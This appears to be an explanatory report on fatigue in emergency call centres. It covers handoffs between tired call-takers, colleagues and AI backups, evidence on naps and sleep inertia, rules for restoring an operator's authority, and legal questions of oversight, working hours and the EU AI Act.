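A call can bounce between an AI and a person when they disagree about it. For example, an AI assistant on the non-emergency line might pass a call to a person because the caller might be having a stroke. The person thinks it's a migraine and sends the call back, and the AI detects a possible stroke again. The simplest protection is to let a call move from AI to a human once and never back. This takes some staff time, but it keeps the caller with human staff.

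### Lost details, repeated questions and wrong summaries

Information is easy to lose when one service takes the call and another sends the ambulance. *Lewis Garfield* (Shah, 2025) describes the case of a 90-year-old man who lived near the border between two English ambulance services and had a bleed on the brain in December 2024. The service that answered the 999 call at 00:44 rated it Category 3, then raised it to Category 2 at 00:58. At 02:33, someone noted that he was "fighting for breath", but the category didn't change. A clinician first reviewed the case at 05:05 and immediately raised it to Category 1. The ambulance arrived at 05:40, and he died four days later.

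Shah, the coroner, wasn't sure whether the first service had recorded the symptoms accurately and passed them on completely. The family also complained that nobody had told them what to do while they waited, such as to avoid moving him after his fall. Shah doesn't mention fatigue in the report, and attributes part of the delay to ambulances queuing outside hospitals. The report required the services to respond within 56 days with a plan or a reason for not having one, but didn't order any specific change to handoffs.

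In another English case, NHS 111 suspected that Chloe Ellis, 29, had a blood clot in her lung. The hospital that saw her never received that assessment, according to Healthcare Management's *Failure to share information led to woman's death*, and she died of the clot in September 2024. Her mother said nobody had told Ellis either, so she couldn't tell the hospital herself. Telling patients what the service suspects would take little effort and provide a backup when a computer link fails, as long as the patient is well enough to repeat it.

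Every extra person relaying information makes it harder to get a clear answer. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Derek Burt* describes a 999 call from the operator of a careline, a phone service for people who need help at home. The operator was relaying what a bedbound woman said about her husband, who was bleeding heavily. When ambulance staff rang back, the woman couldn't reach the phone. An operator in that position has to ask someone else before answering a question such as whether blood is spurting from a wound.

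Having each new person ask everything again catches some mistakes, but it takes time, and callers who repeat themselves may become less convincing. At Dover, staff treated later calls from the sinking boat as less urgent than the first, although the boat was in more danger. A sensible compromise is for the new person to repeat the main facts back to the caller and ask one open question, such as "What's happening right now?"

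That question is especially important after an AI has written the summary. A good call-taker might say, "I didn't catch whether he passed out." An AI summary might leave the point out or, worse, state that he didn't. Neither error is visible on the screen, so the new call-taker has no reason to ask, and the mistake enters the record, where people later treat it as fact. None of the deaths described here involved an AI summary, but the day shift at Dover trusted incorrect written records in much the same way.

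Suppose an AI gets something important wrong in 2% of its summaries, and each call-taker takes ten calls over from it per shift. A call-taker would then see a bad summary about once every five shifts, which is rare enough to make people stop checking, even though a room of ten call-takers would get about two every shift. The software should therefore show the caller's own words beside the summary and mark questions the AI never asked as "not asked" instead of leaving them out.

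### Which remedies have been tested?

The best evidence for structured handovers comes from hospitals. Under a method called I-PASS, the outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a to-do list, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) report on introducing I-PASS, a handover program, for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals. Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 and incidents of preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

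This is impressive, but the researchers compared each hospital with itself at an earlier time, so other changes could account for some of the improvement. Only six of the nine hospitals had a statistically significant fall in errors. The doctors also got training and feedback on their handovers, so a centre that just puts the five headings on a poster can't assume it will get the same result. Starmer and colleagues (2023) later introduced the method at 32 hospitals, where doctors reported 47% fewer harmful incidents related to handovers. This suggests the method works in more places, but the figure comes from the doctors' own reports, not independent checks of patients' notes.

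I-PASS would also need to be much faster in dispatch. At two and a half minutes per case, a dispatcher with six live incidents would need 15 minutes to hand over the desk.

Air traffic control is a closer match because aircraft, like ambulances, keep moving during the handover. The US Federal Aviation Administration's order *Air Traffic Control* sets out four steps. The incoming controller studies the position, gets a verbal briefing that follows a checklist, and then states that they have taken responsibility. Finally, the outgoing controller checks that the briefing missed nothing. The procedure seems to rest more on long experience of what goes wrong than on controlled trials, so it's hard to say which step matters most.

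A handover in which the first call-taker stays on the line until the next person has joined and understands the case is usually called a warm transfer. Inquests in Victoria have repeatedly pointed to the harm caused when this doesn't happen. Christina Lackmann, 32, rang for an ambulance in April 2021 because she was dizzy and numb and couldn't get off the floor. According to The Nightly's *‘Unacceptable’ delays blamed in death of Melbourne woman after triple-zero call*, the service couldn't transfer her to a health practitioner. An ambulance took more than seven hours to arrive, and the coroner found that earlier treatment would probably have saved her.

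A review quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Ambulance ramping* called the lack of a warm transfer a missed opportunity to get more clinical information from the patient. The ambulance service later said it had carried out all seven of the review's recommendations, including having call-takers mention when an ambulance should arrive as they end a call.

In another Victorian coroner's case, a neighbour rang for a man who was too ill to communicate. The neighbour thought they had rung every day for the next two days without an ambulance coming, according to the Coroners Court of Victoria's *Finding into Death without Inquest*. The coroner recommended that the ambulance service consider returning to warm transfer as its main route to a second assessment, according to Coronial. The coroner also wanted call-takers to tell callers what to do if a promised call-back never comes.

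These cases show how a cold handoff can fail, but they can't show how many deaths warm transfers would prevent, because inquests leave out the callers who waited for a call-back and were fine. A warm transfer also ties up two people at once, and it fails if nobody is free to join. That happened in 2021, when Nick Panagiotopoulos's family rang about his heart attack and more than 16 minutes passed before an ambulance call-taker answered the first of their five calls, according to Coronial's *Finding into death of Nick Panagiotopoulos*.

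No published trial appears to have tested any of these remedies in a dispatch room:

| Remedy | Best evidence | Use in dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Structured handover | Fewer errors in hospitals | SECAmb offers dispatchers a checklist |
| Relief briefing | Long use in air traffic control | Santa Barbara County requires a briefing |
| Joint listening | Inquests into cases without it | Victoria used it, then moved away from it |
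| Explicit acceptance | The Kennedy inquest | Santa Barbara keeps dispatchers at the console until relieved |

Explicit acceptance is probably the best place to start, although it has the least formal evidence. It takes a few seconds and seems unlikely to do much harm. A structured handover will help less if people keep interrupting it. In *Critcomms*, a survey of ambulance crews and specialist emergency teams in Scotland, interruptions were the most common barrier to a good handover.

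### Handing over the 4 a.m. call

The remedies might fit together as follows in the hypothetical 911 centre, where a fatigue alarm has flagged a call-taker during the chest-pain call. The times are rough guesses that a centre should test with actors playing callers before using them on real calls.

| Time | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The alarm silently alerts the supervisor | Tired call-taker |
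| 0:10 | The supervisor opens the record and listens in | Tired call-taker |
| 0:30 | The supervisor decides that the call needs someone else and picks a colleague | Tired call-taker |
| 0:40 | The colleague joins on mute, reads the record and listens | Tired call-taker |
| 1:10 | The call-taker introduces the colleague and goes through the first five items aloud | Tired call-taker |
| 1:35 | The colleague repeats the address, the main problem and any doubts, and the caller corrects them | Tired call-taker |
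| 1:45 | The colleague says "I have this call" and marks it in the record | Colleague |
| 2:15 | The first call-taker, who has stayed on mute to answer questions, leaves | Colleague |

A tired call-taker is a poor choice to summarise a case, but may be the only person who knows it. The call-taker should give the briefing aloud while the caller is listening, so that the caller can correct it. If the colleague taking over listens to the call for half a minute before the briefing, they have a chance to notice what it leaves out.

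This handoff interrupts the caller for about 35 seconds and keeps two call-takers on the same call for 95 seconds. The centre often won't have a second call-taker free to join during its busy spell.

If an AI system is the backup, the steps are the same, but the AI should repeat the information back while a person listens until the caller has confirmed it. The software must also record when the AI takes over, so that anyone reviewing the case can tell whether the person or the AI made a later decision.

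Handing over a dispatcher's desk takes longer. The supervisor could move the incidents one by one, starting with the sickest patient, and the incoming dispatcher would accept each one separately. At 40 seconds each, six incidents would take four minutes. Both dispatchers would have cases during that time, but each case would belong to only one of them. The new dispatcher should then contact each crew, because a crew that doesn't know about the change may call the wrong desk.

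### When the tired call-taker should finish the call

In the busy example, calls last two minutes on average. Under the waiting-time formula's assumptions, a call in progress also has two minutes left on average, however long it has lasted. The handoff above takes about that long, so the call would often end before the colleague had properly taken over.

The errors matter more than the time. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a call-taker gets 4% of calls wrong when rested and 8% when tired. Suppose also that a mid-call transfer introduces a new mistake in 3% of calls, and that a supervisor who listens in catches half of the call-taker's mistakes in time to fix them. The choices then look like this:

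- The tired call-taker finishes alone: 8% wrong.
- A rested colleague takes over: about 7% wrong (4% + 3%).
- The tired call-taker finishes with the supervisor listening: 4% wrong.

Letting the tired call-taker finish the call under supervision is the best of the three options. Transferring the call would be better only if the tired call-taker got more than 14% of calls wrong, because more than 7% would then still be wrong after the supervisor's corrections.

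The case for transfer is even weaker if the alarm might be false. With the detector described earlier, only about 30% of first alarms are correct. A flagged call-taker would get about 5.2% of calls wrong on average (0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 4%), which is less than the 7% after a transfer. On these figures, a single alarm doesn't justify transferring a live call, even if nobody is free to listen in. The centre can let the call-taker finish, keep the next call from going to them, and run a second test.

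The 3% and the half are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. If a transfer introduced a mistake in only 0.5% of calls, a rested colleague would get about 4.5% wrong, almost as few as the supervised call-taker. A centre could measure both figures by having actors ring in with scripted emergencies, transferring half of the calls at random, and checking which details are lost.

CPR instructions are the strongest reason to delay a handoff. If the bystander stopped during a 20-second handoff, the patient would miss 33 to 40 chest compressions at the recommended rate. The supervisor should stay on the line and take over only if the call-taker stops giving instructions or gets them wrong.

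Some calls still need to change hands immediately. A call-taker who is falling asleep, or who can't follow what the caller is saying, isn't really handling the call, so there is little to lose by interrupting. The supervisor should skip the briefing, say "I have this call", and ask the caller for the address and what is happening now. On a very long call, such as one where a driver is trapped and firefighters need another 40 minutes, the supervisor can wait for a quiet moment and do the full handoff, because the new call-taker will have plenty of time to make up for the interruption.

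## When is it safe to give control back?

A suspended operator can safely return once they have rested enough to recover, any grogginess from sleep has worn off, and they have passed a check. This might take 20 minutes after an hour of exhausting calls. An operator who has slept too little will often need until the next shift, although a nap can make them fit for limited work sooner. No dispatch centre or telemedicine service appears to have tested a rule for restoring authority, so the evidence comes from nap trials and other kinds of work.

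Twenty minutes is a guess based on the Scottish triage nurses, whose decisions seemed to reset after gaps of 15 minutes or more. The Swedish study found no such effect, but a short break does little harm if it doesn't help. It won't help much if someone has been awake for 18 hours, so the supervisor should ask about recent sleep before choosing the length of the recovery window.

### What a nap at work achieves

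Naps on night shifts help somewhat, but they don't make people as alert as they were at the start. *Improving alertness and performance in emergency department physicians and nurses* (Smith-Coggins, Howard and colleagues, 2006) is one of the few randomised trials on real shifts. In it, 49 doctors and nurses were studied over three consecutive 12-hour nights, and some could nap for 40 minutes at 3 a.m. By the end of the shift, the nappers had fewer lapses on a reaction test and were faster at inserting a simulated intravenous line. They didn't do better on every measure, though, and still had "catastrophic lapses" in a driving simulator after work, according to HospiMedica's *Night-Shift Naps Improve ER Performance*.

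A longer nap may help more than a short one. Patterson, Hilditch and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of a night shift nap on post-night shift performance*, recruited 28 people, most of them ambulance staff, for three simulated 12-hour night shifts, one with no nap, one with a 30-minute nap and one with a two-hour nap. Both naps started at 2 a.m. After the two-hour nap, participants made fewer false starts on a three-minute reaction test at 7 a.m. than on the other nights, and felt less sleepy and tired for most of the morning. But on all three nights, they had more lapses at 7 a.m. than at the start of the shift.

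The comparison somewhat favours the two-hour nap, because people woke from it at 4 a.m. instead of 2:30 and so had been awake for less time by morning. The two-hour nap didn't seem to harm their sleep later that day or the following night.

Patterson, Weaver and colleagues (2020) summarise the wider evidence, which is mixed, in *Should public safety shift workers be allowed to nap while on duty?* Of 11 experiments that measured sleepiness or fatigue, five found a benefit and six found mixed results or no benefit. In the studies they could pool, nappers were less sleepy at the end of the shift by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.72). If sleepiness follows a bell curve, a random napper would be less sleepy than a random non-napper about 61% of the time.

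None of these trials measured whether naps improved call triage. They also offered planned naps to everyone in the nap group, not only to people who had become too tired to work. They therefore provide stronger evidence for scheduling naps in the early hours than for using a nap to help someone recover after an alarm. Planned naps still need spare staff. In the intensive-care study *Scheduled Naps Improve Drowsiness and Quality of Nursing Care*, night-shift nurses could take their 30-minute nap only when enough colleagues were present.

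### Grogginess after waking

A call-taker who has just woken from a nap may do the job worse than before it because of sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and impaired performance after waking. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports that ambulance staff blamed sleep inertia for an incident in which the wrong team went out to a call in a quite different area.

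Experiments have produced different results on how long sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, lasts. In the simulated night shifts, people reacted more slowly immediately after both naps, but tests from ten minutes onwards showed no deficit. *A 30-Minute, but Not a 10-Minute Nighttime Nap* (Hilditch, Centofanti and colleagues, 2016) tested 31 healthy adults on a simulated night shift and found sleep inertia after the 30-minute nap. The Lead South Australia's *Asleep on the job* reports that recovery took up to 45 minutes.

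In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) kept 42 healthy adults awake all night and the next day, then let them sleep only from 4 to 7 a.m. the following night. In the group that did nothing special on waking, reactions in the first 20 minutes after waking were up to 49 milliseconds slower than at 55 minutes. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, seemed to level off after about 35 minutes. Even at 55 minutes, people felt sleepier than they had after a full night's sleep, so someone whose sleep inertia has passed can still be short of sleep.

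*A review of short naps and sleep inertia* (2017) suggests the results vary because people had slept different amounts beforehand and woke at different times. Sleep inertia is usually worse after sleep loss and when people wake between about 3 and 5 a.m. A call-taker suspended at 4 a.m. may well have both problems, so a centre should plan for the longer estimates.

Kovac and colleagues propose that people do no work for 30 minutes after waking. That seems a good minimum, but 45 minutes is safer in the early morning. Suppose the flagged call-taker in the hypothetical 911 centre naps from 4:10 to 4:40. They could return at 5:25, with 95 minutes of the shift left. After a two-hour nap, they would wake at 6:10 and return at 6:55, five minutes before going home, so a long nap after a 4 a.m. fatigue alarm effectively takes them off duty for the rest of the shift.

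A nap may still be worth taking before the drive home. In APCO International's survey, 35% of call-takers and dispatchers said they had fallen asleep while driving. A centre that suspends someone until the next shift should offer them somewhere to sleep or a lift home.

Exercise might shorten the grogginess. Beauchamps and colleagues had one group spend five minutes on deep breathing, arm and neck movements, and squats right after waking. After the short sleep, this group's reactions were 49 milliseconds faster than the control group's. The effect is uncertain because each group had only 14 people and everyone knew which treatment they were getting, but five minutes of exercise is easy enough to try.

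The call-taker's own opinion isn't enough to end the recovery window. Beauchamps and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought their performance had improved after a 30-minute night nap, although tests showed their attention was worse.

### Why authority needs two thresholds

If the same threshold is used to suspend and restore authority, an operator scoring near it would repeatedly lose and regain control. Suppose the centre uses the air-ambulance company's reaction test, which people fail if they score 12 or more. A call-taker's score will vary slightly between tests even if their fatigue stays the same. If each score is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, their status will change after about half of the tests, or about six times in three hours with a test every 15 minutes.

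Each change of control also needs a handoff. If each handoff takes four minutes for a dispatcher with six live incidents, six changes would take 24 minutes and create six chances to lose information.

The centre could borrow TEAR's solution for the robot arm, which was to use two thresholds and a minimum gap between switches. Suppose the centre suspends at 12 or more but restores only at 9 or fewer. It could also require at least an hour's rest first. These invented scores show what each rule would do:

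| Time | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and an hour's rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | 13 | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |
| 4:15 | 9 | Working | Working | Suspended |
| 4:30 | 12 | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |
| 4:45 | 11 | Working | Suspended | Suspended |
| 5:00 | 12 | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |
| 5:15 | 10 | Working | Suspended | Suspended |
| 5:30 | 8 | Working | Working | Working |
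| 5:45 | 10 | Working | Working | Working |

With a single threshold, the call-taker's status changes six times. Two thresholds cut this to four, and adding the hour's rest cuts it to two. With the minimum rest, the centre can also skip the tests before 5:00 and let the call-taker sleep. Anyone who sleeps should get the full 45 minutes after waking, even if the rest then lasts longer than an hour.

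The minimum rest also keeps a centre from mistaking luck for recovery. A centre suspends people after unusually bad scores, which are partly bad luck, so the next score will tend to be better even if the person hasn't rested. The 9 at 4:15 may be partly luck, and without a minimum rest the centre would put a tired call-taker back on the phones.

A wide gap between the thresholds also has drawbacks. Scores of 8 to 11 are typical of night duty, so a centre that required 7 or fewer would keep out people who were performing as well as most of their colleagues. Comparing call-takers with their own usual night scores would be fairer, provided the centre measured those scores when the call-takers weren't unusually tired. The lower threshold also makes false alarms more disruptive, because an alert person who fails one test has to rest for an hour and then do more than barely pass the next one.

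### How a system can miss a recovery

An AI system that assesses people by their recent decisions can fail to detect that someone has recovered if it rarely assigns them cases. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their system, EDA-L2D.

Suppose a call-taker makes a wrong decision, and the AI then takes every call. After the call-taker has slept for two hours, that decision is still their latest on record. The AI therefore keeps the next call too, partly because of a mistake that is no longer a good guide to the call-taker's performance.

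EDA-L2D can escape this loop if it has learned when people usually recover. Its simulated radiologist partly recovered after a midday break, and the system gave the radiologist more cases when accuracy was high. But the break came at a predictable time, and a version that just followed a timetable did equally well. The test doesn't show that EDA-L2D could detect an unexpected recovery at 5 a.m.

FALCON has no way to restore authority during a shift, because Zhang and colleagues reset its count of human decisions only between sessions. If the person in the earlier example took a long nap after their 44th decision, the count would still be 44, and FALCON would treat them as just as tired as before. A centre could reset the count after every break, but this would assume that every break relieves fatigue.

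### Which checks are acceptable in an emergency service

Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally giving the operator a case to see how they perform. Other options test the operator without using a real caller.

| Check | What the centre learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional real calls | Whether the operator handles them well | A caller bears the risk |
| Random exploration by an online system | How different choices turn out | Callers may get choices that the system has no reason to think are best |
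| Shadow decisions | What the operator would have decided | The operator has to work instead of resting |
| Alertness test | Whether reactions are back to normal | It doesn't test judgement |

The centre would learn very little about whether a call-taker has recovered by giving them occasional real calls. Suppose, as before, that a call-taker gets 4% of calls wrong when rested and 8% when tired. A rested call-taker would get ten calls in a row right about 66% of the time, and a tired one about 43%. If the centre initially put the chance of recovery at 50%, ten correct calls would raise that estimate only to about 60%. The centre would also have to know immediately whether each decision was right, which it usually can't.

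Random exploration is unacceptable for restoring an operator's authority, as it is for setting a caller's priority. The centre would be sending a caller with chest pain to an operator it believes is unfit, just to find out whether they still are. Random exploration might be acceptable on a non-emergency line, where an alert colleague could listen in and correct mistakes.

Shadow decisions are much safer. The suspended call-taker listens to a call and records a decision that has no effect. If the call is live, the centre can compare the decision with the backup's, but a difference doesn't show which of them was right. Old recordings are better because the centre can choose calls whose outcomes it already knows, so it doesn't have to wait for feedback.

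The centre can also test call-takers on recordings of difficult calls. Suppose a rested call-taker gets 90% of these right and a tired one 70%. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, 93% of rested call-takers would pass, compared with 38% of tired ones. Such a test would be far more informative than one using ten ordinary calls, although these percentages are invented and a real centre would have to measure its own. Ten two-minute recordings would take 20 minutes, so the test should come after the rest, not during it. The centre would also need a large stock of recordings, or call-takers would start to remember the answers.

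Recordings can't show whether someone would ask the right questions, which is also a limit of testing an AI on past calls. An actor playing the caller could test this, but few centres could find one at 5 a.m.

A reaction test takes only three minutes and puts nobody at risk, so it makes sense as the first check. A centre that wanted more evidence could then add the recordings. Real calls should come last, with another person checking the decisions, as part of a gradual return to work.

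### Returning in stages

A returning call-taker has less to catch up on than a returning dispatcher. The call-taker can start with a new call after a short briefing on anything that changed during the break, such as a road closure or a software fault. They shouldn't take back a call that someone else is handling, because that would put the caller through a second handoff.

Incidents change while the dispatcher rests. A crew that was on its way to a fall may now be at a cardiac arrest, so what the dispatcher remembers could be dangerously out of date. The person handing the desk back should go through every open incident as if the dispatcher had never seen it. If an AI was in charge, its log should also show which decisions it made and which callers are still waiting for a call back.

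Driving research offers some evidence about people who have to take charge too quickly. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, each with 54 participants, in which a partly automated car suggested what to do. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, they came close to the best choices, judged by how people rate the gains and losses. With less time, they tended to take a simple, cautious option whatever the car suggested.

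The drivers weren't tired, so this result shows only the effect of time pressure. Choosing whether to brake is also much simpler than running a dispatch desk, so a centre can't use the 3.5 seconds to decide how long a briefing should take. A rushed dispatcher might similarly fall back on a habit, such as always sending the nearest crew, which is often right but can leave a sicker patient without a crew.

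Letting a machine do the work isn't necessarily restful either. Mou and colleagues cite a test-track experiment in which brain recordings showed more fatigue and mental underload when the car was driving itself but the person might have to take over. This suggests that a suspended operator should leave the desk instead of watching the AI. Time spent watching may make them more tired and shouldn't count towards the minimum rest.

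The centre can return some decisions to an operator before others. Kovac and colleagues recommend giving critical tasks to people who are already awake, delaying non-urgent work for anyone who has just woken, and having colleagues double-check important decisions. In their example, a firefighter who has stayed awake drives to the incident while the others wake up fully on the way. These are proposals, and the researchers found few studies testing whether such measures reduce mistakes at work.

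For the call-taker who woke at 4:40, a staged return might look like this:

- 5:25: Takes a reaction test. If the score is above 9, the suspension continues.
- 5:30: Answers non-emergency calls only.
- 5:50: Answers emergency calls and can send help, but needs a second opinion before closing a case without it.
- 7:00: Goes home to sleep.
- Next shift: Gets full authority back if the reaction test is normal.

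The call-taker doesn't get back the power to close cases alone that night, because a 30-minute nap doesn't replace the lost sleep and its benefit may fade. *Effects of a Short Daytime Nap on the Cognitive Performance*, a review of daytime naps, found improvements mainly 30 to 120 minutes after waking, and cites research in which they lasted up to two and a half hours. Night naps may differ, but the centre should repeat the reaction test if several hours of the shift remain.

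This takes much less staff time than keeping the call-taker off the phones. In the earlier example, checking one call-taker's decisions not to send an ambulance took about ten minutes of a clinician's time per hour, so the service still gains most of an hour's work. If the tired call-taker tends to over-triage instead, the second opinion should apply to borderline ambulance requests, as long as the check never delays help for a patient who might be in danger.

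A call-taker whose fatigue came from an hour of cardiac arrest calls doesn't need all these stages. After a 20-minute break and a normal result on a reaction test, they could go straight back to emergency calls, perhaps with a colleague checking the first few.

### Skills that fade while AI decides

A single suspension won't make anyone lose their skills. If a call-taker works 160 hours a month and spends three of them suspended, they lose about 2% of their practice. The risk comes when an AI takes over the same decisions night after night, because people who work mostly nights might then rarely make them.

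Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation wears away the skills and attention people need to oversee it. They draw on Bainbridge (1983), who called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They also warn that people who learn a job with AI may never develop these skills. New call-takers might be most at risk, since experienced ones have years of practice to fall back on.

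The evidence in this position paper comes from other kinds of work, such as writing software. Nobody seems to have measured skill loss among dispatchers who share decisions with AI, so it's unclear whether their skills would fade over weeks or years. The danger is greatest during an outage, when people who are out of practice would suddenly have to make every decision, possibly at 4 a.m.

A centre could limit the damage by recording how often each person makes each kind of decision. Anyone who falls below a minimum could work some day shifts without the AI or practise on recorded calls while alert. These calls could come from the same collection the centre uses to test recovery, as long as no call is used for both.

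Lost skill could also keep someone suspended for the wrong reason. A call-taker who returns after weeks of the AI making most of the difficult decisions might do badly on the recorded calls despite being fully awake. A system that judged fatigue only by mistakes would suspend them again, giving them even less practice. If their reaction test is normal but their decisions are poor, they may need training rather than more rest.

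## Who may suspend an operator, and who answers for the result?

A supervisor should usually order the suspension, under rules the service's medical director has approved in advance. The service will probably have to answer for what the backup does next. No law seems to specifically cover suspending a tired operator and putting an AI system in charge, so a service has to work out its legal position from separate laws on working hours, AI, data protection and negligence.

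### Who should give the order

Operators should always be able to suspend themselves, because this requires no monitoring. But some won't notice or admit that they are tired, so a service can't rely on self-suspension alone.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires US helicopter ambulance pilots to complete a risk worksheet before a mission, covering crew fatigue and other stressors (*Operations control centers*, 2025, and the rule printed before it). At companies with ten or more air ambulances, a specialist on the ground verifies the entries. If the risk exceeds a level the company set in advance, the pilot needs a manager's approval to fly. A dispatch centre could similarly require call-takers with a high fatigue score to get approval before closing a case.

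A supervisor can judge things a fatigue score leaves out, such as whether the call-taker is in the middle of CPR instructions and whether anyone is free to take over. But with five callers waiting, the supervisor has a strong incentive to judge every call-taker fit to continue.

The medical director has more clinical authority and no stake in that night's queue, but is probably asleep at 4 a.m. It makes more sense for the director to decide beforehand which powers an operator loses first and what evidence justifies removing them.

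If software alone could suspend operators, it would apply the same threshold to everyone, and nobody would have to confront a colleague. However, most first alarms would probably be false. Also, if the AI in a system like the one Mou and colleagues tested is worse than its designers believed, the operator it replaced might have been the one to notice.

Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to deliberately assign human oversight to particular people, who need to understand when something is wrong and have enough control to fix it. A suspended operator has lost that control, so the centre needs a rule that no AI system can suspend the last person able to switch it off.

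Suppose software suspends anyone, including the supervisor, who fails two tests in the same hour, with the accuracy assumed in the earlier examples. It would order a suspension in about 4% of operator-hours. If the results in different hours were independent, it would suspend a lone supervisor at least once on about 40% of 12-hour nights. Most of those suspensions would be justified, so the centre couldn't ignore them. It would need a deputy, such as an on-call manager, to take over before the supervisor rests.

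### The right to contest a suspension

An operator who disagrees with a confirmed alarm should hand over first and object afterwards. Otherwise the people least aware of their own fatigue would be the most likely to stay on. The objection should go to someone who didn't order the suspension and can see the readings behind it. If the alarm was wrong, the service should correct the record and restore any lost pay.

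Access to the fatigue readings can decide whether an operator succeeds in challenging a suspension. *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, published by the trade union Union Syndicale, describes a Spanish case in which a worker got an automated dismissal reversed using logs that showed a data-entry error had triggered it. A call-taker might similarly discover that the software had compared their reactions with somebody else's baseline.

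The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the people affected can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. The UK has loosened its version but kept the right to contest. Repeated unpaid suspensions might well count as significant, but an hour's paid rest probably wouldn't.

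Some remote doctors may have stronger protection. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to suspend the account of someone who works through a digital labour platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Whether the directive covers a telemedicine company depends on how the company organises its doctors' work, and taking a doctor off the rota for a few hours may not count as suspending an account.

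### Legal limits on hours

With a limit on hours, nobody has to judge whether a particular person is fit. US aviation has had such limits for dispatchers for decades.

The helicopter ambulance rule covers operations control specialists, who brief pilots on the weather and monitor flights. Companies may not schedule them for more than ten hours in a row. Anyone scheduled for more than ten hours in a 24-hour period must get at least eight hours' rest by the time they have worked ten hours. If a shift overruns ten hours, the company must give the specialist eight hours' rest before the next one. There are exceptions for emergencies beyond the company's control.

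The shift must also start early enough for the specialist to become "thoroughly familiar" with the weather, the flights in progress and the state of the helicopters before doing any other work on a flight. This time counts towards the ten hours, so a 20-minute briefing leaves at most nine hours and 40 minutes for flights. The rule doesn't set a fixed length for the briefing, so a company can allow more time on a stormy night.

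Airline dispatchers have a very similar rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aircraft dispatcher duty time limitations*. They need time to learn the weather along the route before they dispatch an aeroplane. In their legal memo for the FAA, *Aircraft Dispatcher Duty Time*, Bury and Griffith (2015) explain that training and other assigned work count as duty. An airline therefore can't schedule a dispatcher for four hours of classes followed immediately by a full ten-hour shift. But "duty" means work for the airline, so hours in a second job don't count towards the limit.

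Both rules require a dispatcher or specialist to stay until another qualified person takes over or their flights no longer need them, even if that means working more than ten hours. A fatigue rule for ambulance dispatch would need the same provision, because leaving a desk unattended is worse than keeping a tired dispatcher on duty.

Most call-takers have much weaker protection:

| Workers | Limit on hours | Required rest |
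|---|---|---|
| US airline dispatchers | 10 hours in a row, with limited exceptions | Normally at least one full day off in seven |
| US helicopter ambulance control specialists | 10 hours in a row, except in emergencies | At least one full day off in seven |
| EU and UK employees, including call handlers | An average of 48 hours a week, and of 8 hours in 24 for night workers | 11 hours a day, with exceptions |
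| US 911 call-takers | No general federal limit | No general federal minimum |

The EU's Working Time Directive and the UK regulations based on it allow exceptions for services that must run continuously, such as ambulance services, usually with equivalent rest at another time. UK workers can also opt out of the 48-hour limit. A 12-hour night shift can therefore be legal. Self-employed clinicians generally fall outside these rules, so a doctor could finish a day at a clinic and then answer video calls until midnight.

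In the US, federal law requires overtime pay for most 911 staff but doesn't cap adults' hours. States, local policies and union contracts can set their own limits.

A ten-hour cap would end the hypothetical call-taker's shift at 5 a.m. instead of 7 a.m., so it wouldn't have prevented the 4 a.m. alarm. The cap would add only 20 minutes of staff time per desk each day. With 20-minute overlaps for briefings, two long shifts take 24 hours and 40 minutes, while three shorter shifts take 25 hours. The harder part is finding three people a day for the desk instead of two, especially in a small centre.

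### The EU AI Act in the control room

The EU AI Act treats many dispatch tools as "high-risk", which means they are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the relevant category. It includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets dispatch priorities, as well as emergency patient triage systems.

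An AI tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot signs of a life-threatening emergency. This closely resembles the cardiac arrest tool tested in Copenhagen. Software that alerts staff to an urgent call waiting in the queue is also high-risk. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords isn't, because it doesn't evaluate them. An AI backup that made decisions about calls on its own would clearly be high-risk.

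These examples help interpret the law but don't settle its meaning. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that even the final version won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they must also be able to override or stop the system. The organisation using it must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

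The Act doesn't seem to require a person to approve every dispatch decision. But a centre that suspends its only overseer would struggle to show that anyone was overseeing the AI. Leaving the tired operator in that role wouldn't help much either. Even an alert overseer who stops the AI needs somewhere to send the caller. If every call-taker is busy, stopping the AI could leave someone with chest pain with no one to talk to.

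### Fatigue detection under the same Act

The EU AI Act bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover fatigue, because the Act classes it as a physical state, like pain. The digital-rights group CDT (2025) says such systems are otherwise permitted.

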